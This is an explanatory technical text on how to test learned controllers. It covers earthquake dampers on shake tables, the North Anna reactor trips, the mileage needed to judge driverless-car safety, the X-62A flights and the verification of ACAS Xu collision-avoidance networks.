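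Before reinforcement learning, the network's peak drift under random shaking was 0.37, somewhat lower than the estimated 0.44 without control. In the El Centro test, its peak drift was 0.90, roughly twice the value expected without control. Someone who had tested this network only with random shaking might have approved it.

### Earlier experiments

Researchers have also tried to shorten the training. In *Rapid Controller Generation for Vibration Suppression of Structures Using Direct Excitation*, the damper shakes the building gently, and the building's response provides the training data. This could work in a finished building, where shake-table training is impossible. The researchers evaluated the method in simulations of 9-storey and 27-storey buildings and in shake-table tests. But gentle shaking does not show how a building moves once an earthquake has cracked its walls, so the network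 would have to extrapolate to the movements it is meant to suppress.

Experiments of this kind go back to the University of Illinois in the 1990s. Bani-Hani, Ghaboussi and Schneider (1999), in *Experimental study of identification and control of structures using neural network*, put a quarter-scale model of a three-storey steel frame on the university's earthquake simulator. A hydraulic actuator at the base pulled on four tendons attached to the first floor. In the second part of the study (1999), they compared two networks, one with a single sensor and one with three, with a conventional optimal controller.

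The Illinois team trained its controllers using other networks, called emulators, rather than by trial and error on the table. It had first trained the emulators to predict how the frame would respond to a command. If the emulators predicted something wrongly, the controllers could learn the mistake. A test on the real frame could reveal this, because the frame's response did not depend on the emulators.

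### Ten good records and an eleventh earthquake

Zhang's frequency sweep showed that, before reinforcement learning, the single-storey network reduced the floor's displacement below about 1.7 Hz but increased it above that frequency, compared with no control. The finished network did not have this defect.

Suppose a laboratory tests the defective network with ten earthquake records, all from places with similar soil and all with their strongest shaking between 1.0 and 1.6 Hz. The network reduces the building's sway in all ten. An eleventh earthquake, on harder ground, shakes most strongly at 2.2 Hz, and the building sways more than it would with the damper switched off.

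A network with this defect is as likely to pass the ten tests as one without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Ten more records from the same kind of soil would not change that, but different records would. If the laboratory picked records at random with dominant frequencies spread evenly from 0.5 to 3 Hz, each would have a 48% chance of falling below 1.7 Hz and missing the defect. The chance that four records would all miss it is 0.48⁴, or about 5%, and for ten records it is less than 0.1%.

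Real earthquakes contain many frequencies at once, so the boundary would be less sharp than in this example. A sweep is quick to add, since going from 0.5 to 3 Hz at Zhang's rate of 0.01 Hz per second takes just over four minutes. But a sweep can't replace the earthquake records, because a network may respond differently to a mixture of frequencies than to each one alone.

Delay is one reason why a controller can help at one frequency and do harm at another. Measuring, calculating and moving the cart all take time. If the controller tries to oppose the building's velocity but its force arrives late, the share of the intended damping that remains is:

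remaining share = cos(360° × frequency × delay)

The three-storey frame sways most easily at 1.63, 4.59 and 6.31 Hz. The table shows the effect of a 50-millisecond delay, chosen for illustration.

| Frequency of the sway | Lag of the force | Remaining share of the damping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.63 Hz | 29° | 87% |
| 4.59 Hz | 83° | 13% |
| 6.31 Hz | 114° | −40% |

At 6.31 Hz the share is negative, so the damper adds energy to the sway. With records that mainly excite the slowest pattern, performance would drop only slightly, and the engineers would have little reason to suspect the delay.

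A delay can also grow after installation. According to *Artificial neural networks for wireless structural control*, wireless sensors avoid expensive cables in large structures, but their delays and lost data can reduce the controller's performance. The study proposes a neural network to compensate for these problems. A shake-table test with cables would be weak evidence of how the same controller performs with wireless sensors.

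### From a small frame to a building

The carts in these experiments are heavy compared with the frames. The cart weighed 28% as much as the floor it steadied in the single-storey test, and about 5% as much as the three floors together in the three-storey test. Zhang also simulated a 100-tonne damper in the Canton Tower, a 610-metre tower in Guangzhou that weighs nearly 200,000 tonnes. At 0.05% of the tower's weight, that damper has much less influence on the building, so the percentage reductions from the laboratory do not apply there.

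In *Full-scale shake table tests of a reinforced concrete building*, Rebecchi, Calvi and colleagues used two nominally identical full-scale concrete frame buildings to test a new hydraulic mass damper. They deliberately gave the buildings a weak ground storey, a common cause of collapse. Tests like this could also provide evidence about a learned controller, but if a concrete building cracks in one test, it will respond differently in the next. Training a controller on the building by trial and error would damage it long before the hundredth trial.

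Real-time hybrid simulation is a cheaper option. Part of the structure is real, a computer simulates the rest, and actuators apply the simulated movements to the real part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for Real-Time Hybrid Simulation of Civil Structures*, by Niño, Palacio-Betancur and colleagues, combines this method with reinforcement learning. A laboratory could test a real damper with a simulated 40-storey building and repeat the earthquake as often as needed, but the result would depend on the simulated building as well as the controller.

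Damage changes a building's frequencies. If cracks reduce the stiffness by 36%, the frequencies fall by 20%, because they are proportional to the square root of stiffness. The 1.63 Hz frame would then sway most easily at 1.30 Hz, and a network trained on the undamaged frame might have the wrong timing for the rest of the earthquake. In *Damage-aware structural control based on reinforcement learning*, Jedlińska, Pisarski and colleagues trained a semi-active controller that takes damage into account, but in simulation.

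Strong earthquakes can also require more force than the actuator can deliver. Zhang limited the motor to 5 volts. In the El Centro test, the three-storey network with eight values never used more than 33% of that. If the voltage grew in proportion to the shaking, an earthquake three times as strong would bring the motor to its limit. Even stronger shaking would make the building sway more without increasing the damper's force, and the cart might run out of track. Because the test reached only a third of the limit, it provides no evidence about either situation.

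### A camera that shakes

Vibration can also affect software that has nothing to do with earthquakes. Suppose a camera on a delivery robot feeds a network that locates pedestrians. The image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60°, so each degree takes up 32 pixels. On rough ground, the camera tilts back and forth by 0.2° in each direction, 30 times a second. The greatest blur during one exposure is:

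blur = 2 × 0.2° × sin(180° × 30 × exposure time in seconds)

In bright daylight, an exposure of 1 millisecond is enough, and the blur is about 1 pixel. At dusk, the camera may need 10 milliseconds, which increases the blur to about 10 pixels. This smears a distant pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide by half their width, and the network may miss them. A vibration test in a brightly lit laboratory would not reveal this problem, even with the network running.

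Vibration can also make still objects seem to move. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second and vibrates 29 times a second, it takes each picture at a slightly earlier point in the vibration cycle than the last. The whole scene then seems to sway once a second, by up to 6 pixels each way. A network that estimates speed from successive pictures could estimate a nonzero speed for a parked car.

A conventional vibration test would find neither problem if the laboratory only checked that the camera took sharp pictures afterwards. To test the network's decisions, the laboratory has to run the network on pictures taken during vibration, at different frequencies and in different light, and count the pedestrians it misses. It can then compare this count with the count for the same scenes taken with a steady camera.

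### North Anna, 2011

On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 11 miles from the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia, and both reactors shut down automatically. At first, the cause seemed to be a loss of external power. The next day, ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Safe shutdown achieved at Dominion's North Anna site following 5.8 magnitude earthquake* (2011) repeated this explanation, which came from Dominion, the plant's owner. An early event description, NRC's *North Anna*, gave the same sequence, in which the power loss stopped the turbines, which tripped the reactors.

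Later analysis replaced this account. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis Summary*, both reactors tripped about 11 seconds after the earthquake because of a "negative flux rate" signal. Detectors near a reactor measure its power by counting neutrons. A sudden drop in the count can mean a control rod has fallen into the core, so the protection system shuts the reactor down.

Bhargava, Heacock and Hendrixson (2015), in *Mineral, Virginia USA MW 5.8 Earthquake of 2011*, report that Dominion traced the detectors' signal to the earthquake, which had moved the detectors and the core barrel, a steel cylinder around the fuel. The core's movement had also slightly changed the nuclear reaction, so the signal was partly an effect of the shaking and partly a real change. All three authors worked for Dominion, but the NRC's analysis agrees with them about which signal tripped the reactors.

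Dominion ran more than 600 tests after the earthquake and found no damage to any safety system, even though the peak north-south acceleration at the base of the containment building was 0.264 g, more than twice the design value of 0.12 g. The strong shaking lasted only one to three seconds, depending on the direction. Anyone who checked only whether the hardware survived would have called the result a complete success, although the earthquake had produced misleading readings.

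It is harder to say whether the shutdown was a wrong decision. The signal was designed to indicate a fallen rod, and no rod had fallen. But shutting down a reactor during an earthquake beyond its design basis is a sensible precaution.

The shaking also caused false alarms in the electrical system. It triggered relays that protect transformers from sudden changes in internal pressure, which cut off the plant's external power. One of the emergency diesel generators later failed. The NRC estimated the chance that such an event would lead to core damage at 1 in 5,000 for one reactor and 1 in 25,000 for the other. Even if each device responds to shaking in a way that is safe on its own, the combined responses can leave the plant with fewer safe options.

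A shake-table test of the protection computers could not have produced the neutron signal, because that signal came from the core and the detectors moving relative to each other, and no laboratory puts a reactor core on a shake table. Engineers would have to feed the computers detector signals calculated for an earthquake or recorded during a real one. The same approach was needed for the false touchdown signals on Mars Polar Lander.

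A neural network in the protection system would need this test even more than a conventional limit would, because an earthquake disturbs many sensors at once and would give the network an unusual combination of readings. Comparing several sensors would protect less than usual, because the same shaking affects them all.

### When to score the decisions

A vibration test should include the controller's decisions if shaking can change the controller's inputs and if its commands matter during the shaking. If the hardware only has to survive, checking it afterwards is enough.

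| Equipment | How shaking reaches the software | What to score besides survival |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damper | It is the intended input | Sway compared with the damper switched off, at several frequencies and strengths |
| Robot with a camera | Blur and apparent movement | Missed and false detections compared with a steady camera |
| Reactor protection computer | Movement of the detectors and the core | False trips, and delays in tripping when a trip is needed |
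| Hospital computer that analyses stored scans | It does not, unless hardware fails | Nothing further |

Comparing a learned damper only with an uncontrolled building sets too low a standard, because a simple passive damper might reduce the building's motion just as much without any software. The network would then add risk for no benefit. Each earthquake record also needs its own limit, because an average over all records can obscure one in which the damper increased the motion.

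If the manufacturer retrains the network, the survival results for the motor, rails and circuit boards apply to the new version only if it does not drive the cart much harder. The laboratory would have to repeat the closed-loop tests, but it could run most of them in simulation and use the shake table to check a few, including those in which the simulated damper performed worst.

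## Road and flight testing of learned controllers: how much failure-free operation shows

When a driverless car drives through a city, its software receives real inputs, and its commands affect what the car encounters next. A dangerous defect can therefore cause a crash, so each mile without a crash is some evidence that the software is sound. The same is true of an aircraft flown by a neural network. But the worst failures are so rare that a car may drive millions of miles without one, even if its software is not safe enough.

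By mid-2026 the largest driverless fleet had driven enough miles to establish how its injury rate compares with that of human drivers, but not how its death rate compares. Nobody could test long enough to confirm the failure rates required in aviation. Developers also keep changing the software while they count the miles, and engineers disagree about whether the count should restart after each change.

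### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose a controller fails at random moments, on average λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is:

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

A controller with a high failure rate would need a lot of luck to get through a long test. By convention, engineers reject any rate at which the chance of such luck is below 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains:

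λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If a controller runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, its failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. This means that a controller with a higher rate would pass the same test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

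| Highest rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (upper limit of SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,200 years | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The last row is the limit for catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered it a reasonable requirement. Even at this limit, there is about a 10% chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But the limit excluded software faults, and the aviation guidance on software set no failure probability because no available method could support one.

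Systems that act only on demand are easier to test. The earlier calculation for four reactor channels assumed a shared defect that prevents a trip on one demand in 100,000. Supporting that figure requires about 300,000 demands without a failure, which would take 208 days at one simulated demand per minute. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, accepted no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Supporting a claim at that limit requires about 30,000 demands without a failure, or 21 days of testing at the same rate.

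### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same bound to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

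Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if failures do occur.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

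Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, so the safer the cars are, the longer it takes. If a single death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the distance in the first row rises from 275 million to 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot programmes, but warned that some uncertainty would remain.

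### What the count takes for granted

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and a paper by Littlewood and Strigini had already set out the general problem for conventional software. Both papers treat the program as a box that receives inputs and returns outputs, so their arguments apply equally to a neural network. They show that the bound is impractical for very low failure rates and that it holds only under four conditions, each of which road and flight tests can violate.

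The formula treats each hour or mile as an independent trial, but fog can make every car in a fleet fail on the same morning because they all run the same software. If failures come in groups of ten, a clean record is much more likely to be luck, and the 275 million miles required become 2.75 billion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts the statistics to tests that may depend on one another.

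The test inputs must also resemble those in service. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 0.5% of those miles are in snow. Those 1.4 million snowy miles show only that the death rate in snow is below 218 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human average. If the cars then move to a city where 5% of their miles are in snow, snow alone could cause about 11 deaths for every 100 million miles they drive, and this would still be consistent with the clean record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another.

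The system has to stay the same throughout the failure-free operation being counted. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini, who defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion in a discussion among safety engineers but noted that their inference assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

Finally, the 3/T bound holds only if someone notices every failure. A crash is hard to miss, but a car that cuts off a cyclist may leave no trace if the cyclist brakes in time. If observers notice only half of the failures, the bound rises to 6/T. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. A neural network that decides how far to open a valve may have no agreed correct output to check against.

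### Two attempts to get round the bound

Repairing defects during testing improves a program more and more slowly, because frequent defects show up early and each later repair removes a rarer one. This limits what developers can gain by extrapolating the improvement instead of waiting for a long failure-free run. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program and found that 23 defects would have to be removed before it met an aviation-style target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

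The other idea is to have three teams write separate programs and let the programs vote. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will almost never fail together. But Butler and Finelli show that a test can't confirm the independence. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably miss it, and the engineers would conclude that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

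### Driverless cars by mid-2026

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has by far the most published driverless mileage. It lists about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The total is nearly equal to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the fleet drove those miles in commercial service rather than in testing before release.

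Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused. Readers can estimate the number of crashes behind each comparison from the published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Is the difference clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,026 crashes | 185 crashes | Yes |
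| Crash with an airbag deployment | 435 crashes | 78 crashes | Yes |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 crashes | 3 crashes | Yes |
| Death | About 3 deaths, at the national rate | Too few to compare | No |

Chance can't explain the gap between three crashes and the human figure of 58, even though three is a small number. At 95% confidence, the fleet's true average over that distance is at most 7.8 such crashes, which is 13% of the human figure. This calculation treats the human figure as exact.

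For deaths, even a perfect record would fall just short of the 275 million miles, and the actual record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash because the human rate includes such crashes too. The national rate also covers country roads and motorways, so it is a poor benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly in cities.

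An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate works out to about 64 crashes, so the counting uncertainty is about 25% either way, much less than the difference between the two rates.

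Robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never tell the police about, so the IIHS researchers first had to make the crash counts comparable. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes would normally have reached the police. Injury crashes, which leave less room for such judgements, were 81% less frequent than with human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

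The study's analysis was independent, but its mileage data came from Waymo, which supplied it voluntarily. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This method covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

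The IIHS average also combines cities with very different results. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small. A record from Phoenix is therefore a poor predictor of performance in San Francisco, and an even poorer one for a city with snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

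Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the human benchmark because, they argue, the average driver has an older car without good automatic braking, so the comparison may mostly show the value of better brakes. An earlier study of insurance claims tested this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern assistance systems. Newer cars therefore seem to explain little of the difference. Because Waymo collaborated on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, an independent repetition would make this more convincing.

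### Twenty-one flights of the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Between December 2022 and September 2023, neural networks trained largely in simulated combat flew it for DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA counted 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in that period. In September 2023 the networks flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet and reached closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

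Two safety pilots were on board and could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before trying attacks, and the agents had to follow training rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft. The X-62A began as a flying simulator for testing unproven control software, so it can hand control back to the pilot when the software approaches set limits.

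If the agents had needed no rescue in any of the 21 flights and their software had never changed, the probability of a rescue on a given flight would be below 13%, at 95% confidence. If the software changed before every flight, each version would have only one flight without a rescue, which would show only that its probability of needing one was below 95%, at the same confidence.

Despite these figures, the pilots and the limits kept the risk acceptable, and engineers can verify the limits by conventional methods. The flights also showed that agents trained in simulation could control a real fighter close to another aircraft, which many engineers would have doubted. But a flight without an accident is evidence about the agent, the pilots and the limits together, so it can't show how the agent would perform alone.

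The Air Force was confident enough to let its civilian head, Frank Kendall, ride in the X-62A in May 2024 while an AI agent flew it. It also began converting ordinary F-16s in Florida for further tests with safety pilots, and a later DARPA programme moved on to combat beyond visual range. Each new aircraft or task starts with few flights of its own.

### Whether an update resets the count

Strictly, any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free operation. A repair can introduce a new defect, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse the new defect could be. For example, A320s that had received software version L104 were recalled despite the long record of version L103+. The reason to restart the count is stronger for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change every weight and therefore the response to any input.

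Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many software versions. On a strict view, they are evidence of how Waymo's past versions performed on average, and only the miles driven by the current version are evidence of how that version performs.

How much driving this takes depends on the outcome being measured. The fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or almost 4 million a week. The next table uses the national rate for deaths and the human rates implied by Waymo's figures for other outcomes.

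| Outcome | Clean miles needed to match human drivers | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.8 million | A day and a half |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 14 million | 25 days |
| Death | 275 million | 16 months |

In practice, a new version would have some injury crashes, but the comparison would still be quick. In one week, a version as good as the average so far would have about three injury crashes, while human drivers would have about 15. A company that updates its software every month could therefore accept the strict answer for injuries and check each version separately. It would barely have time to do this for serious injuries, and it could never finish for deaths before the next update.

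Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reject a decline in how often safety drivers take over from test cars as evidence of safety. Some developers prefer to cite this trend, which makes each version seem better than the last. But takeovers can become less frequent on average even if a few updates make the car worse, and the latest update may be one of them. Takeovers also depend on the driver, who may intervene unnecessarily or, after months without trouble, trust the car too much to intervene in time.

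### The reply from conservative Bayesian inference

The strict answer is based only on miles driven, but developers usually have other evidence. They may have simulated the new version, and it may use the same simple emergency braking system, which they verified separately. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with the test result, using the likelihood ratio from the opening section.

Ordinary Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify them all. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". It then uses whichever set of probabilities compatible with that belief gives the most pessimistic answer.

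In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the design goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The developer is 90% confident of having met it, and wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. In the most pessimistic case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate. Such a car is unacceptable, but only barely, so it has the best chance of producing a clean record. After n miles without a death, the confidence is:

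confidence = 0.9 × e^(−gn) / (0.9 × e^(−gn) + 0.1 × e^(−hn))

Here g is the goal, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and h is the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With n at 69 million, a car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of a clean record, and one at the human rate has a 47% chance:

confidence = 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

So the prior evidence reduces the driving required from 275 million miles to 69 million. But a developer who starts with only 10% confidence that the system meets the goal needs 476 million miles, more than the ordinary bound requires.

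The method can also handle an update, for example when the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death and the developer has some confidence that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

An update therefore partly resets the count, and the reset is smaller the more confidently the developer can rule out that the update made the controller less safe. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city whose roads the developer believes are no more dangerous.

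In the last row, the new version needs 170 million miles, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the developer had strong evidence that the old version met its design goal, but has only a much weaker belief that the update did no harm.

The argument now depends on whether the developer can justify the 99%. If a process has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected probability of success next time as (n + 1) / (n + 2). By this formula, ten harmless updates in a row would support 92% confidence that the next will be harmless, and 99% confidence would take 98 harmless updates. Confirming that each update was harmless would itself require a lot of driving.

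Conservative inference also requires many more miles than the classical method once failures occur. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, supporting a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles with conservative inference and 5 billion with the classical method. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future.

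The strict answer is the better default for a thoroughly retrained network, because hardly anyone could defend 99% confidence in it without new evidence. For a small change behind an unchanged, separately verified safety system, discarding the old miles would waste good evidence. A developer who wants to keep counting those miles should state the confidence figure and its basis before the new version goes on the road, so that others can dispute them.

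### Why software can't be aged in an oven

Oven ageing works in the nuclear type tests because heat speeds up the chemical reactions behind wear by a known factor. A program has no such reaction to speed up. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too high. Overloading a computer with messages often reveals defects, but nobody can say how many ordinary hours one hour of overload represents, so the result can't be converted into a failure rate.

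Engineers can speed up testing by supplying inputs faster than the system would receive them in service. According to Butler and Finelli, the gain depends on how often the system needs a new input in service. They assumed that testing one input takes 0.1 seconds and that the system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. A flight controller that takes ten inputs per second would then need an average of 1.14 million years of testing before its first failure, while a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days. A reactor's emergency shutdown system also rarely receives a demand in service, so testing it with hundreds of thousands of simulated demands is feasible.

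Today's computers can also run many simulations at once. With 100,000 simulated aircraft, each running ten times faster than real time, 3 billion hours would take about four months. The remaining obstacle is that the simulator has to be right about conditions so rare that no real aircraft may have met them yet. If the simulator omits a condition that occurs once in 10 million hours and makes the controller fail, the controller could pass all 3 billion simulated hours and still fail in real flight 100 times as often as the target allows.

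### Choosing the difficult miles

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by simulating only the situations in which a failure is likely. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles. A simulation of 1,000 varied cut-ins then replaces 10 million miles of driving as far as cut-ins are concerned. If the car handles all of them, its rate of cut-in crashes is below:

(3 / 1,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per mile

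The estimate depends on how often cut-ins happen. If they actually happen once every 2,000 miles, the limit is five times as high. Only real driving can measure that frequency, and it is also the only likely way to discover a situation that nobody thought to simulate.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates its own traffic instead of relying on a fixed list of situations. In about 6,000 simulated runs, the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed about once every 240 miles, compared with about once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. A planner that crashes this often can be rejected without a long road test.

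Confirming that a good planner matches human drivers would take about 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash, which is also feasible. But the simulator gave Autoware's planner the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so the result doesn't cover crashes that start when the neural network processing camera images misses a pedestrian. To cover those, developers need realistic sensor data, preferably with blur and glare recorded on real roads.

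Simulation and selected scenarios are most useful before an update goes into service. They can expose many bad versions cheaply and help justify the prior confidence that conservative inference needs. Miles driven in service are then useful for checking the rates of crash outcomes that are common enough to count, and for finding situations that the simulator left out.

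## Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft: what box tests, target tests and proofs each show

Driving and simulation test a controller on a sample of its inputs. If a neural network is small enough, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. Researchers have developed much of this technique on ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

Such a proof is much better evidence about the network's decisions than any environmental test of the box that contains it. But it doesn't cover how the aircraft moves after each decision or how the onboard processor rounds numbers, and both have turned out to matter.

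### A two-gigabyte table in 45 small networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3° per second.

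Engineers calculated a score for every advisory in advance and stored the scores in a table. The table described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) covers 120 million situations with five scores each and takes up more than 2 GB. A modern computer can easily hold it, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that older, already certified units could hold a version smaller than 120 MB.

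They therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. Most later studies use a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so it contains 13,305 trained numbers. Together, the networks contain about 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 MB at four bytes per number.

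The network only approximates the table, and where two advisories have nearly equal scores, a small error can change which one is best. With ordinary training, a network kept only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues raised the share to between 90% and 94% by penalising errors more heavily if they could change the best advisory. In simulated encounters the network nevertheless did better than the table on most measures, because it smooths out the jumps between table entries. A disagreement with the table is therefore not always a mistake, and someone has to work out which disagreements are mistakes.

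### Three standards for one box

Manufacturers of aircraft equipment usually work to three standards from RTCA, a US standards body. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes equivalent texts.

| Standard | What it covers | What it can show about ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| DO-160 | Tests of the finished box, including heat, altitude, vibration, power disturbances and lightning | The box keeps working in those conditions |
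| DO-254 | Design of the electronic hardware, especially complex chips | The circuits calculate as their designers specified |
| DO-178C | Development and verification of the software | The program meets its written requirements |

DO-160 has several categories for each test, so a manufacturer can choose, for example, the vibration level for a helicopter or for an airliner cabin. Category X means that nobody performed the test. Skipping a test can be sensible, as with icing for a box in a heated cabin, but a box "tested to DO-160" may never have had a lightning test, so a buyer has to read the list of categories. EUROCAE (2026) lists ED-14H, its version of the next edition, among the standards in development.

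No category on that list covers the network's decisions. If the test requires only that the box keep sending correctly formatted advisories at 55 °C, a box that sends the wrong advisories will pass.

### Why code coverage says little about weights

DO-178C grades software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. At the three highest levels, engineers must measure how much of the code their tests execute. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at Level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can affect the outcome on its own.

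Measuring code coverage works well for a conventional program because a special case usually has its own lines of code. If a programmer wrote a rule for intruders approaching from behind and no test includes such an intruder, the coverage report lists those lines as unexecuted.

A neural network has no separate lines of code for each kind of encounter. Its program is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces negative sums with zero. Testing one encounter runs every line of the loop. Among 300 neurons, some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the same test also covers both outcomes of the program's only decision, whether to replace a sum with zero. Code coverage is then 100%, and it would still be 100% if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers.

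The network's scores follow a different formula for each combination of neurons that output zero. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and each test tries only one of them.

DO-178C also has rules for data files that a program reads, and a developer could treat the weights as such a file. But those rules depend on a reviewer being able to say what each value should be, such as the length of a runway, and nobody can do that for an individual weight in a network.

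### A proof with two neurons

Verification tools examine the weights directly. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, which rises from 0 to 2 as an intruder gets closer. Its output, y, is positive for a turn away from the intruder and negative for a turn towards it. The network has two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

The developer wants to show that y is never negative. Trying x at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. None of these is negative, but the tests don't cover the values of x in between.

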